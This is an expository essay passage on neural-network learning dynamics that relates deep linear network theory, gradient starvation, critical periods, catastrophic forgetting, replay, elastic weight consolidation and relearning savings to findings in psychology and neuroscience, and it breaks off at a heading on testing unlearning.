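Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, studied a deep linear network with two layers of weights, in which every unit adds up its weighted inputs. The network takes in an item, such as a canary or an oak, and predicts each property, such as whether the item moves or has bark. Gradient descent reduces the squared error of these predictions. The second layer changes the course of learning, but it does not let the network compute anything new, because two weighted sums in a row amount to one weighted sum.

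The theory follows strands of structure in the data, which Saxe and colleagues call modes. Each strand links a difference between items to the properties that go with it. With a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose, one strand separates animals from plants and another separates the bird from the fish. A strand's strength, s, measures how much of the data it accounts for. (Strands and strengths come from the singular value decomposition, a standard way of splitting a table of numbers into independent patterns.) Let a be the amount of a strand that the network has learned, which starts near zero and ends at s. With one layer of weights, a grows at the rate

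s − a

and with two layers, starting from small and equal weights, it grows at the rate

2a(s − a)

The one-layer rate is the Rescorla–Wagner rule in continuous time, with the change proportional to the error. The second layer multiplies the same error by 2a, because a is now the product of two weights and each weight changes in proportion to the other. If a starts at a₀, the two-layer solution is an S-shaped curve:

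a(t) = s·e²ˢᵗ / (e²ˢᵗ − 1 + s/a₀)

The table shows the percentage the network has learned of two strands, which have strengths 4 and 1 and both start at 0.001. Time t is in units that depend on the learning rate.

| Time | Strength 4, two layers | Strength 1, two layers | Either strand, one layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1% | 0.3% | 39% |
| 1 | 43% | 0.7% | 63% |
| 1.5 | 98% | 2% | 78% |
| 2 | 100% | 5% | 86% |
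| 3 | 100% | 29% | 95% |
| 4 | 100% | 75% | 98% |
| 5 | 100% | 96% | 99% |

The strong strand reaches half its final value at time 1.04 and the weak one at 3.45. Although the error is greatest at the start, almost nothing happens then because a is so small. The rise from 10% to 90% takes 0.55 units of time for the strong strand and 2.20 for the weak one. If both start at a millionth instead of a thousandth, they reach the halfway point later, at 1.90 and 6.91, but the rises take just as long. With small enough starting weights, each rise therefore looks abrupt compared with the wait before it, even though neither the data nor the learning rule has changed.

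Networks learn broad distinctions first because these are usually stronger. Saxe and colleagues showed this for data from a simulated evolutionary tree, in which properties pass down the branches and occasionally mutate. The split nearest the root was the strongest, and each finer split was weaker than the last.

The gap between stages also produces temporary errors. Suppose animals move, plants have roots, and each of the four items has one property of its own, which for the canary is flying. The network's prediction that a salmon can fly is then the sum of three contributions: ¼ from what all the items share, ¼ from the animal–plant strand and −½ from the bird–fish strand. These cancel once the network has learned all three. When it has learned only the first two, it gives the salmon a value of ½ for flying, although no training example showed a flying salmon. In a one-layer network that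 starts from zero, the three contributions grow in proportion, so the error never appears.

### The findings in children

Saxe and colleagues wanted to explain known findings from developmental psychology. Children generally learn broad distinctions before finer ones, and long periods with little change can end in abrupt reorganisation. Young children also hold false beliefs they can't have learned from direct experience, such as that worms have bones. When children hear a new fact about one animal, younger children extend it to distant relatives, while older children extend it only to close ones. The network reproduces this narrowing because its internal representations of different items start out alike and separate as it learns more strands.

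The agreement is qualitative, and the findings came before the theory, so it supports the theory less than a successful new prediction would. The theory also fits poorly with the well-known finding that people name things most readily at a middle level ("bird" rather than "animal" or "robin"). For an ordinary tree of categories, the theory always gives the broadest level the advantage. Saxe and colleagues reply that naming studies test older children and adults, so the results need not conflict with the order in which infants learn categories. But they concede that people often learn middle-level categories first even in artificial learning experiments that control how often each item appears. Their theory can produce this only if middle-level categories are unusually different from each other.

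The theory also contains no competition between strands. Because it assumes squared error and uncorrelated inputs, each strand follows its own learning curve. A strong strand is learned sooner than a weak one but does not affect how the weak one is learned.

### When one feature leaves little error for another

Networks that classify inputs usually train on a different loss. For two classes, it is the logistic loss, ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ), where the margin m is the network's score in favour of the correct class. The size of its slope, 1/(1 + eᵐ), is the error signal that trains the weights. This signal is 0.5 when m is 0, 0.119 when m is 2, and 0.018 when m is 4. Language models train on the many-class version, called cross-entropy.

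Suppose feature A alone already gives a set of examples a margin of 4. Another feature, B, present in the same examples, then receives an error signal of 0.018 instead of 0.5, about 28 times smaller. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect "gradient starvation" in an analysis of how frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. Pezeshki and colleagues (2020) developed the general theory in *Gradient Starvation*.

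An effect resembling blocking appears in a single unit whose weights for A and B grow at a rate equal to the error signal. If A is trained alone until its weight is 4, and A and B are then trained together for 100 units of time, B's weight reaches 0.77. If A's weight also starts at zero, B's weight reaches 2.64 in the same time. As in the Rescorla–Wagner model, B gains less weight because A has already reduced the error they share.

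Blocking weakens if training continues. After 10,000 units of time, B reaches 2.95 in the blocked condition and 4.95 in the control condition, so its shortfall has shrunk from 71% to 40%. B keeps growing slowly because the logistic error never reaches zero, whereas in the Rescorla–Wagner model a blocked cue stops growing permanently once the error is gone. The logistic error also doesn't turn negative when two strong features that both favour the correct class appear together, so it doesn't produce overexpectation, and neither do Dawson's perceptrons.

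In gradient starvation, both features are usually present from the start of a single training run, and in this respect it is closer to overshadowing than to blocking. Learning the faster feature reduces the error before the network has learned much of the slower one. The Rescorla–Wagner model also gives the more intense of two cues a larger share of the associative strength, in proportion to α. The imbalance can be much greater in a network with hidden layers, because how fast the network learns a feature also depends on how much of it the network has already learned.

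Pezeshki and colleagues' formal definition departs further from conditioning. Their features are independent patterns in how the network's output responds to its weights across the training set, rather than cues that an experimenter chooses. Feature 1 starves feature 2 if making feature 1 stronger lowers the fully trained network's response to feature 2. They proved that this happens for two weakly coupled features of unequal strength. The proof is for a two-class task with a penalty on large weights, and for a network so wide that its output is nearly a linear function of its weights. Under squared error, the final response to each pattern depends only on that pattern's own strength, so starvation by this definition can't occur. Rescorla–Wagner blocking fits the same everyday description, but the theorem doesn't cover it. Blocking does occur under squared error, because it concerns cues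 that appear together on the same trials.

Pezeshki and colleagues tested the idea on images of handwritten digits in two colours, training a network to tell low digits from high ones. Colour agreed with the label in 80% or 90% of training images, depending on the subset, but in only 10% of test images. Because a quarter of the labels were wrong, the digit's shape could give at most 75% accuracy. Ordinary training reached 91.1% accuracy on the training images and 23.7% on the test images. Adding a penalty on the size of the network's outputs, which keeps a strong feature from removing nearly all the error, raised test accuracy to 68.4%.

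The network trained with the penalty still learned colour. When the images contained only colour, both networks scored 9.4%, so both relied on it. But the network with the penalty gave less confident answers and had learned enough about shape for shape to outweigh colour when both were present. Pezeshki and colleagues chose their settings with access to the test images, as researchers normally do in this task, so the result shows that the penalty can control what a network learns, not how well the network would perform elsewhere. In this data set, the Rescorla–Wagner model would also favour colour, which was the more reliable cue during training.

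Photographs of celebrities gave a similar result. Blond men made up 0.85% of the training set, and an ordinary network judged hair colour correctly for 40.35% of them. A version of the penalty with four tuned settings raised this to 83.24%, while average accuracy fell from 94.61% to 91.64%. Starvation is not always harmful, because a network that ignores weak features may avoid fitting noise if the strong feature remains reliable after training.

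### Early deficits that later training does not repair

If early learning leaves less error to drive later learning, the order of training examples can have lasting effects. Biologists have known of such effects in animals since the 1960s. A kitten with one eye closed early in life permanently loses vision in that eye, while the same closure later does little harm. The usual explanation is that biochemical changes make the brain's connections harder to alter as it matures, which ends the "critical period".

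Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, looked for the same pattern in networks that recognise objects in small photographs. To imitate a cataract, they blurred each image by shrinking it from 32 × 32 pixels to 8 × 8 and enlarging it again. They removed the blur after a varying number of epochs (passes through the data), then trained for another 160 epochs on sharp images. If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, the network ended with up to three times the normal error. When they blurred the images for only 40 epochs, the damage was greatest if the blur began at around epoch 30, and blur late in training had almost no effect.

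The harm also depends on the type of deficit. Training on upside-down images or shuffled labels did no lasting harm. Pure noise did less harm than blur, apparently because the network learns from blurred images that fine detail does not exist, but learns little about images from noise. Achille and colleagues also measured how strongly the network's output depended on its weights. This dependence rose early in training and then fell, and it peaked when the network was most sensitive to blur. After a long period of blur, the middle layers, which normally handle detail, remained underdeveloped.

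Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2023), in *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks*, reproduced several of these effects without any nonlinear units and with a constant learning rate. Their network has two parallel pathways, like two eyes, whose outputs add up. With two layers in each pathway and small, equal starting weights, the amounts a and b of a strand that the two pathways carry grow at the rates

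2a(s − a − b) and 2b(s − a − b)

The bracket is a shared prediction error, as in the Rescorla–Wagner model. If s is 4 and both pathways start at 0.001, each ends at 2 without a deficit. If pathway B is frozen until A reaches 1, A is 1,000 times as large when B resumes learning. Both then grow in proportion to their own size, so this ratio never changes, and A ends at 3.996 and B at 0.004. With one layer per pathway, the rates would lack the factors 2a and 2b, so the pathways would split the remaining error equally and end at about 2.5 and 1.5. This is the partial blocking of the Rescorla–Wagner model, and a second layer makes it almost complete. Freezing B after both pathways have reached 2 has no effect, because no error is left.

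Kleinman and colleagues' simulations, with four layers per pathway, behaved in this way. When they froze one pathway for the first 150 epochs, the other learned all the structure. A deficit in the middle of training affected only the strands that the network had not yet learned, and a late one affected none. The researchers also imitated an experiment by the neuroscientist Ray Guillery, who damaged a small part of the open eye's retina while the other eye was closed. The closed eye later took over vision for only the damaged part. Similarly, the network's deprived pathway learned only the strand that the researchers had removed from the other pathway.

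In these simulations, the deficit changes which pathway stores the structure but leaves the network's final output the same. To study lasting loss of performance, Kleinman and colleagues trained networks to fill in the missing entries of 100 × 100 tables, first one built from ten underlying patterns and then one built from five. Long training on the first table made a three-layer network worse at the second, and the effect was larger in deeper networks. With 2,000 known entries the harm was permanent, but with 3,000 or 4,000 it disappeared. Early training thus does lasting damage only when several solutions fit the later data.

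*Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features* (2024) objects that the two-pathway result does not show that a whole network becomes harder to train, because the experimenters put a defect into half the network and the other half compensates for it. The objection is fair, but it applies less to the table-filling experiment, in which the whole network trains on both tasks.

The learning rate poses a more serious problem for the claim that the damage is permanent. In the original photograph experiments, the rate fell by 3% per epoch, so a network that saw blurred images for 100 epochs began its recovery at less than a twentieth of the starting rate. Pawlak (2025), in *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks*, repeated the main experiment and found the same loss of accuracy, but the loss almost disappeared when he returned the learning rate to its initial value after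 the blur. Achille and colleagues had also found critical periods at a constant rate and concluded that a falling rate was not the cause. But their constant rate for photographs was 0.001, a fiftieth of the initial rate in their main experiment, and Pawlak found that low rates after the deficit made recovery worse. Much of the apparently permanent damage therefore resulted from too low a learning rate during recovery.

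Achille and colleagues argued that because networks have no biochemistry, critical periods may come from learning itself rather than biological ageing. But a falling learning rate is a network's closest equivalent to ageing, and Pawlak's result suggests that it accounted for much of the effect in photographs. The linear networks support the argument better because their learning rate stayed constant. They show that competition for a shared error can produce a critical period without any loss of plasticity. Critical periods in kittens are therefore not by themselves evidence of a biochemical cause, though the linear networks do not show what the cause is.

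Evidence from animals doesn't settle the matter either. Raising cats in the dark lengthens their critical period, which wouldn't happen if the period simply ended at a fixed age. But experience could also trigger the biochemical changes, in which case both explanations would predict the delay. Achille and colleagues propose only that researchers test whether the brain's loss of connections results from early learning rather than ending it.

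### Tests in transformers

Transformers, the attention-based networks behind most language models, break several of the theory's conditions. They minimize cross-entropy, their inputs are correlated, and attention multiplies learned quantities together. In small examples, they still learn broad distinctions before finer ones, as the theory predicts. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, trained a two-layer transformer on sentences that each give an attribute and then name an organism that has it. The model separated animals from plants by epoch 20 and learned finer categories, such as living in water, between epochs 40 and 200. In *Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of Neural Language Models* (2026), a transformer trained on an artificial grammar had learned the broadest word categories by step 24,000, the middle ones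 by step 69,000 and the narrowest by step 134,000.

Both experiments used nested categories, in which breadth and strength are correlated. Zhao and Thrampoulidis also tried classes that differed only in how many contexts contained them, and the network learned the more common classes first, as a theory based on strength predicts. Their proof that waiting time is inversely proportional to strength assumes squared error and treats the vector for each context as freely adjustable, rather than computed by a transformer. They leave cross-entropy and the role of the architecture as open problems.

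The architecture can also affect the order in which a network learns. *Focus and Dilution* (2026) analyses attention trained from small starting weights and finds long plateaus followed by abrupt changes, much as in the deep linear network. During the first stage, however, the weights that determine where attention goes barely change, because their gradient vanishes at the starting point. *Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs* (2026) reports that shallow transformers can learn attention in one step, but only after the output layer is partly trained. A network may therefore be late to learn a strand that depends on attention, even if that strand is strong in the data, and the strengths of the strands alone would not predict the delay.

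Two papers from 2026 apply gradient starvation to transformers, but their arguments differ in strength. *Syntax vs. Semantics* argues that grammar dominates the gradient and so masks the learning of meaning. Its proof approximates the loss by a quadratic bowl, steep in the directions for grammar and shallow in those for meaning. Progress in one of these directions has no effect on progress in another. The proof therefore explains why meaning is learned later, as Saxe and colleagues' theory does, but it doesn't show that learning grammar interferes with learning meaning.

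*Grokking as Structural Inference* (2026) describes real competition for the error between attention and the layers after it. The later layers can memorise the training examples faster than attention can learn the underlying structure, and as the loss falls, so does the upper limit on the gradient that reaches attention. This limit is proportional to the square root of the loss and to how sensitive the later layers are to their input. A hundredfold fall in loss therefore lowers the limit tenfold if that sensitivity stays the same, but by less if memorising increases it.

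A sudden improvement also may not correspond to a single newly learned strand. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), many attention heads in controlled experiments gradually learn to copy continuations of earlier patterns, and their combined effect appears as one sharp transition. In the deep linear network, by contrast, each strand has its own sharp rise. Both explanations can produce the same loss curve, so telling them apart requires measuring individual heads. *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* (2026) adds that the heads influence one another as they learn, and that the common simplification of training parts of the model separately hides this influence.

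## Forgetting and relearning in controlled training experiments

Training can limit what a network learns later, and it can also destroy what the network learned before. Psychologists studied this second effect long before language models existed. When a learner stops giving a response, it may have lost the memory or only the ability to express it. Psychologists have long distinguished the two by measuring how quickly the learner relearns the response, and researchers now use this method on networks.

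### Catastrophic interference

In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a multilayer network on the 17 single-digit sums that contain a 1, such as 1 + 1 and 9 + 1. Once it answered them all correctly, they trained it on the 17 sums that contain a 2. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) reports that the network's score on the first set fell from 100% to 20% within five rounds of the new training, to 1% after ten, and to zero after 15. McCloskey and Cohen named the effect catastrophic interference, and many researchers now call it catastrophic forgetting. The psychologist Roger Ratcliff independently found it in several other types of network.

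People also forget old material when they learn something similar, but more gradually. In a 1959 experiment by Barnes and Underwood, people learned pairs of a nonsense syllable and an adjective, then learned new adjectives for the same syllables. McCloskey and Cohen gave a network a similar task, with extra input units to indicate which list it should recall. *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex* (McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly, 1995) compares the results. People could still recall more than half of the first list after their performance on the second had levelled off. The network lost almost all of the first list before it gave any correct answers from the second.

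The cause is that different memories share the same weights, and a single unit trained with the delta rule is enough to show it. A training step on a new item changes the unit's output for an old item by

c × (error on the new item) × (dot product of the old and new inputs)

where c is the learning rate. If the two items have no inputs in common, the dot product is zero and the old memory is safe. Suppose instead that item 1 has the inputs (1, 1, 0) and a target of 1, while item 2 has the inputs (0, 1, 1) and a target of −1. They share the middle input.

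| Training, starting from zero weights | Final weights | Output for item 1 (target 1) | Output for item 2 (target −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item 1 only | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Item 1, then item 2 only | 0.5, −0.25, −0.75 | 0.25 | −1 |
| Items 1 and 2 in alternation | 1, 0, −1 | 1 | −1 |

The last row shows that one set of weights can fit both items. Training on item 2 alone doesn't reach those weights, because the error on item 2 contains no information about item 1.

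Many early remedies for forgetting reduced the overlap between the hidden units that different items used. French's method, activation sharpening, made the most active hidden units for each item slightly more active and the others less active. This reduced forgetting as long as there were not too many items. But overlap also lets a network apply what it learned about robins to a sparrow, so networks with little overlap generalise worse.

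McRae and Hetherington found another remedy, which is more relevant to language models. After they trained a network on random samples from a highly regular domain, new items from that domain caused no catastrophic interference. French's explanation is that the network had already captured the regularities, so new items resembled old ones and required little change. Language models also have extensive training before fine-tuning, but it should help less with arbitrary facts, such as a person's telephone number, which do not follow from any regularity.

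### A fast memory and a slow one

McClelland and colleagues used catastrophic interference to explain why damage to the hippocampus seems to affect recent memories more than older ones. In the 1950s, surgeons removed much of the hippocampus from both sides of the brain of a patient known as HM. He could no longer form lasting memories of events and had lost those from the weeks and months before the operation, but his older memories seemed intact. Experiments on animals found a similar pattern. In two studies of rats, damage to the hippocampus within a day of learning reduced performance to chance, while later damage did much less harm.

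In three animal studies, animals with hippocampal damage did better after a longer delay between learning and testing, so other parts of the brain must have gained some of the memory in the meantime. If the brain had instead made two copies of each memory at the start, and the copy in the hippocampus faded sooner, these animals would always have done worse after a longer delay.

In McClelland and colleagues' complementary learning systems theory, the hippocampus stores a new experience quickly, in a form that does not disturb existing knowledge. It later reinstates the memory many times in the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, and each repetition changes the connections there a little. Because other experiences come between these repetitions, the neocortex can adjust to the new memory without losing older ones.

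They illustrated the benefit with a network that had learned facts about plants and animals. They tried two ways of teaching it that penguins are birds that can swim but can't fly. When they trained it on penguins alone, it learned quickly but began to treat all animals, and to a lesser extent plants, as swimmers that can't fly. Its answers about other birds became much worse. When they mixed the penguin facts with the original material, the network had to see the penguin facts more times to learn them but made almost no new errors about other things.

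A second argument for slow learning in the neocortex applies even without interference. Suppose a learner estimates an average by moving its estimate toward each new observation by a fraction ε of the difference. If ε is 1, the estimate is just the latest observation. If the observations are independent, the variance of the estimate eventually settles at ε/(2 − ε) times that of a single observation, which is one nineteenth for ε = 0.1. Small steps therefore make the estimate more accurate, but an event that happens once barely changes it. Having two stores with different learning rates avoids the compromise a single store must make between accuracy and memory for single events.

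This argument applies to any learner, biological or artificial, that keeps adjusted weights and discards its examples. The claim that mammals solve the problem this way rests on evidence from brain damage, which the theory was built to fit. McClelland and colleagues rely on a personal communication from the neuroscientist Michael Merzenich for their claim that concentrated practice causes similar harm in real brains. He had found that highly repetitive movements impaired coordination and made neurons in the relevant area respond more alike, and that varied exercises could correct the problem.

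### Replay and elastic weight consolidation

The theory's most direct engineering counterpart is replay, in which a network stores old examples and trains on them again alongside new ones. In the example above, each switch between the two items halves the remaining error, so alternating between them soon produces weights that work for both. Dharshan Kumaran, a neuroscientist at DeepMind, told R&D World that complementary learning systems theory had inspired parts of the company's networks that play video games such as Space Invaders. These networks keep recent episodes of play in a memory buffer and mix them into training, so that one run of similar experiences does not dominate training. Kumaran had worked with McClelland on extending the theory, so he was well placed to know about its influence but was not a neutral judge of it.

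Replay requires access to the old data. A company can mix some of its original training text into later training, but someone who downloads a language model usually receives the weights without the training text. They can have the model generate text to replay, but that text may omit the rare facts that most need protection.

Elastic weight consolidation does not need old examples during the new training. Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced it in 2017, drawing on the idea that the brain protects a memory by making the connections that support it harder to change. After training on task A, the method records the value of each weight, θ*, and estimates its importance, F, from how strongly the network's predictions depend on it. Training on task B then minimises

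loss on B + (λ/2) Σ F(θ − θ*)²

The second term pulls each weight back toward its old value like a spring, and the springs are stiffer for important weights. The constant λ sets the overall strength of the pull.

In the example above, training on item 1 leaves the weights at (0.5, 0.5, 0). The third weight's importance is zero because item 1 doesn't use it. With very stiff springs on the other two weights, training on item 2 moves only the third weight, to −1.5, and both outputs are then correct.

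Elastic weight consolidation can fail where replay succeeds. Suppose item 2 has the inputs (0, 1, 0), so it uses only the middle weight. Replay finds weights that give the correct output for both items, (2, −1, 0). It can raise the first weight to compensate for lowering the second, because item 1 depends only on their sum. Elastic weight consolidation usually treats the importance of each weight separately, so it penalises these changes even though they cancel out for item 1. With λ = 1 and an importance of 1 for both weights, the middle weight ends at −0.25, which gives outputs of 0.25 for item 1 and −0.25 for item 2. Both are wrong, and changing λ only improves one at the expense of the other. The method also stores two extra numbers per weight, or about 3 billion for a language model with 1.5 billion weights.

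Language models may still store some of the knowledge they appear to have forgotten. Zhou (2026), in *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, cites a 2025 study by Zheng and colleagues that attributes much of the apparent forgetting to a loss of task alignment, meaning that the model no longer applies its knowledge to the task. Zhou also cites O'Neill (2026), who taught a model invented facts one after another and found that storage could survive after the model stopped answering correctly. If a model still holds the knowledge, its test score exaggerates how much replay or elastic weight consolidation would have to protect, and brief retraining might be enough. Studies disagree about whether larger models forget more or less.

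### When grouped practice helps

Replay works because mixing old and new examples helps train a network's weights. People also tend to learn better from mixed examples when no simple rule governs the task, but when one does, they tend to learn better if related examples are grouped together. Psychologists call mixed practice "interleaved" and grouped practice "blocked", a term unrelated to Kamin's blocking effect.

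In *Curriculum Effects and Compositionality Emerge with In-Context Learning in Neural Networks*, Russin, Pavlick and Frank (2024) proposed that in-context learning and weight training could account for this difference. They adapted a task from an earlier study of people, with 64 items that varied in two features, such as the length and angle of a line. One feature determined an item's category in the version with a simple rule, while both features mattered in the other version because the boundary between the categories ran diagonally. They showed the networks 32 items to learn from, either one category at a time or in random order.

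A network that could learn only by changing its weights did better with mixed examples in both versions. When the examples were grouped, it forgot the first category while learning the second, just as McCloskey and Cohen's network forgot its sums. Russin and colleagues then trained a network on many related tasks until it could learn a new one from examples in its input. With its weights fixed, this network did better on tasks with a simple rule, and it learned those tasks better when the examples were grouped.

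Finally, they let this second network learn in context and by gradient descent at the same time, and it reproduced both human preferences. When the rule was simple and the examples were grouped, the network answered almost perfectly from its input, so gradient descent barely changed the weights. When the boundary was diagonal, in-context learning failed and the errors produced large weight changes, so grouped practice again caused catastrophic forgetting.

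However, Russin and colleagues had first trained this network on tasks with simple rules and grouped examples, and they attribute its preference for grouping to that training. The experiment shows that both preferences can exist in one network, but not that in-context learning generally favours grouped examples. Their test of existing language models is better evidence of a general preference, because they had not trained those models themselves. The models had to predict the locations of coloured animals when colour determined one coordinate and the type of animal determined the other, and they also did better with grouped examples. But ordinary text tends to keep related material together, so these models may also have acquired the preference from their training.

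The two kinds of learning interact in a way that works like blocking in the Rescorla–Wagner model. If the context already predicts the answer, little error remains to change the weights, so the network retains little once the context is gone. The published version of the work, *Parallel trade-offs in human cognition and neural networks* (2025), is named after such trade-offs. Brown University's *Researchers uncover similarities between human and AI learning* (2025) reports that the harder a task is for the network to get right, the more likely the network is to remember it later. Frank had studied the same paradox in people and attributes it to errors, which prompt the brain to update long-term memory.

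### Why poor recall does not show erasure

In 1885, the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus described savings, the tendency to relearn material faster than it was first learned. Savings show that some of the original learning remains even when a person can no longer recall it.

Extinction in animals gives similar evidence. *The molecular memory code and synaptic plasticity* (Gershman, 2022) reviews experiments in which animals reacquired an extinguished response faster than they had first learned it. Pavlov observed spontaneous recovery, and researchers have since confirmed it many times. Both effects also appear in other kinds of learning, including learned movements. Neither effect should occur if extinction simply reversed the original learning.

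These results count against the Rescorla–Wagner account of extinction as unlearning, and against a simple biological version in which extinction weakens the same synapses that learning strengthened. Gershman notes that when experimenters strengthen a synapse with electrical stimulation, reverse the change and then strengthen it again, the second strengthening is no faster than the first. He concludes that synapses alone may not store the memory and suggests that molecules inside the cell help store it. That proposal is speculative, but the behavioural evidence that some of the original learning survives extinction does not depend on it. Some theories hold that the animal stores extinction as a separate memory. Latent-cause theory, for example, treats extinction as learning about a different situation.

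Relearning does not always show savings, however. French describes rats that learned to expect food after 40 seconds, then after 8 seconds, and then after 40 seconds again. The rats took as long to return to 40 seconds as they had to make the earlier change, which suggests that the second lesson had erased the first. Other rats learned both intervals together and could later switch between them quickly. French points out that a simple multilayer network would behave in almost the same way. The gradual forgetting seen in people therefore can't be assumed to occur in every animal or for every kind of memory.

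In a network, whether savings are possible depends partly on the number of layers. A single linear unit learning one association shows none, because it follows the Rescorla–Wagner equation. With two layers, as in Saxe and colleagues' network, the amount learned, a, is the product of two weights, u and v. If these weights can differ, a approaches its target s at the rate

(u² + v²)(s − a)

A network with u = 2 and v = 0 outputs zero, as does one with u = 0.01 and v = 0, but the first begins to relearn 40,000 times as fast. Later training could produce the first state by removing the connection in the output layer while leaving the earlier layer intact. Retraining the two networks would reveal a difference that testing their outputs could not.

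Researchers began measuring how quickly networks relearn lost material almost as soon as catastrophic forgetting became known. Hetherington and Seidenberg found in 1989 that networks that seemed to have forgotten everything could often relearn it very quickly. Later work found cases in which more of the original learning was lost. According to French, most discussions of the problem since then have considered both the network's answers and its speed of relearning.

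### Relearning invented facts in a language model

Fast relearning alone doesn't prove that a particular fact survived, because the model may only have become familiar with the names in the fact, the possible answers or the form of the question. Zhou designed an experiment to separate these possibilities in Qwen2.5-1.5B, an Alibaba language model with about 1.5 billion weights.

Zhou created 576 facts by combining six relations, eight possible answers for each relation, and 12 invented names for each answer. He used 384 facts to develop the method and kept 192 for the main results. One fact was that an invented thing called Myrorak has the element zoridium. Each fact went through three histories in separate training runs:

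- In the learned history, the model saw that Myrorak's element is zoridium, along with an unrelated code for Myrorak.
- In the control history, it saw the code for Myrorak and that something else, Dalooq, has the element zoridium. It therefore saw both the name and the answer but never the link between them.
- In the wrong-answer history, it saw the code for Myrorak and that Myrorak's element is queltrium.

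Zhou rotated the facts through all the histories, which prevented easy facts from favouring one condition. After this first stage, the model trained on about 3,000 other new facts without replay. Zhou then took copies of the model from step 100 of this training and taught each copy the correct fact, using the same two sentences regardless of its history.

Zhou measured the log-odds of the correct answer, ln[p/(1 − p)], where p is its probability normalized over the eight possible answers for that relation. An even guess among the eight gives −1.95. Zhou then averaged the rise in log-odds during relearning over measurements taken after 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 updates. Savings are the difference in this average between two histories, in nats.

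| Comparison | Mean savings (nats) | Training runs with a 95% interval above zero | Updates saved, relative to learning a new fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned and control, main experiment | 0.177 | 3 of 3 | about 18% |
| Learned and control, repeated with three histories | 0.170 | 2 of 3 | 19% |
| Wrong answer and control | −0.002 | 0 of 3 | −5% |
| Learned and wrong answer | 0.171 | 3 of 3 | 24% |

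A difference of 0.177 nats means that relearning increased the odds of the correct answer by a factor about 1.19 times as large for a learned fact as for a control fact. The three runs of the main experiment gave differences of 0.160, 0.209 and 0.162 nats. The wrong-answer history gave no advantage over the control, so practice at answering a question about Myrorak's element does not seem to explain the effect. But the wrong answer may have competed with the correct one during relearning, which could have hidden a small benefit from practice. For this reason, Zhou treats the comparison between the learned and wrong-answer histories as an upper limit.

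Facts the model had never seen took 3.7 to 4.0 updates to reach a probability of 0.9, and earlier learning saved only about 0.69 of an update. Zhou measured performance after two and four updates but not after three, so the estimate of the saving depends on interpolation. It also compares the 192 facts with a separate set of new ones, which makes it less reliable than the measure in nats. The advantage from earlier learning was greatest after about two updates and had almost disappeared by 16.

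The model had also not completely forgotten the facts. At step 100, the log-odds for learned facts were still 0.38 to 0.43 nats higher than for control facts, a larger difference than the savings. Zhou tried to find a training procedure that removed this gap. One reduced it to 0.09 nats, but only by damaging the model so badly that it performed at chance in both conditions.

In a simple model of training, a head start would reduce apparent savings, although in principle it could produce them. With logistic loss, the error signal shrinks as the correct answer becomes more likely, so a single unit that differed only in having a higher starting output would gain less log-odds. Consistent with this, savings rose to between 0.222 and 0.264 nats when Zhou used statistical adjustments to compare learned and control facts with similar starting scores. These adjustments work well only where the two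 groups overlap, and they cannot remove differences that Zhou did not measure. The result is good evidence that a partly forgotten fact is easier to relearn than its current score suggests, but it does not show that savings survive complete forgetting.

Zhou originally planned to compare models with different training histories only once their answers had become equivalent by a fixed standard. He abandoned this plan after finding that even models with the same history, trained from different random seeds, differed by more than the standard allowed.

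Savings did not follow visible forgetting. From step 50 to step 250, savings stayed between 0.18 and 0.21 nats, while the gap in the answers fell to about 0.4 nats and then rose to between 1.1 and 1.5, although the model was not trained on the old facts again. This rebound looks somewhat like spontaneous recovery, which Qiao did not find in linear attention. But it occurred while further training was changing the weights, whereas an animal's extinguished response can return after a period of rest.

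All these results come from one small model trained on invented facts with three random seeds. They don't show where the model stores what remains of a forgotten fact.

### A forgotten language in speech models

In *Lost but not erased*, Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026) looked for where such traces are located in speech-to-text models. They wanted to understand children adopted into a country with a different language, who usually lose their first language but as adults can relearn its sounds faster than other people can. Korean-born adoptees in Sweden and the Netherlands, for example, learned to distinguish Korean sounds unusually quickly. But the adoptees in Sweden judged Korean grammar less accurately than other Swedish speakers did, so the advantage does not extend to the whole language.

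The researchers trained models on English, French or German, and then switched them abruptly to another of these languages. Each model had 109 million weights, and the training data for each language contained about 1,000 hours of speech. They switched one model to French after it had learned basic German. Within 4,000 updates, its accuracy at predicting the next piece of a German word had fallen to 25.9%, close to the 25.4% it scored when the audio was scrambled. Its accuracy in French eventually reached 93.6%, compared with 93.7% for a model trained only on French.

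The German score may exaggerate how much German the model forgot. The researchers measured it by connecting the model's sound-processing part, which changed during training, to the original part that writes German. Accuracy could therefore fall because the two parts no longer matched, even if the sound-processing part still carried information about German. Simple classifiers trained on internal activity found more information about German sounds in this model than in the one trained only on French, mainly in the first four of its 12 sound-processing layers.

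When the researchers trained the model on German again, it reached 70% accuracy in 14.3% fewer steps than the model trained only on French. A model that had switched from English to French was a stricter comparison, because it had also learned and lost a language related to German. The model that had previously learned German still needed 12.8% fewer steps than this one, so most of its advantage came from having learned German in particular.

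To find out which layers caused the difference in relearning speed, the researchers swapped groups of layers between the German-to-French model and the French-only model, then retrained both. Swapping the first four layers reduced the difference the most. This is stronger evidence than the classifiers provide, because it shows that these layers affect relearning and don't just contain information about German. It also fits the two-layer example above, in which an early weight survives while the output disappears. Plantinga and colleagues suggest that early layers resist change because later layers depend on them, but their experiment does not test this directly.

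Plantinga and colleagues also avoided the falling learning rate that had complicated the studies of blurred photographs. They increased the rate at the start of training and never lowered it afterwards, so a fading ability to learn can't explain the traces in their models. Lasting traces in adoptees are therefore not enough to prove that the brain loses plasticity at a certain age. The researchers do not rule out a role for biology, since their models do not mature as children do.

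### Testing whether unlearning removed knowledge

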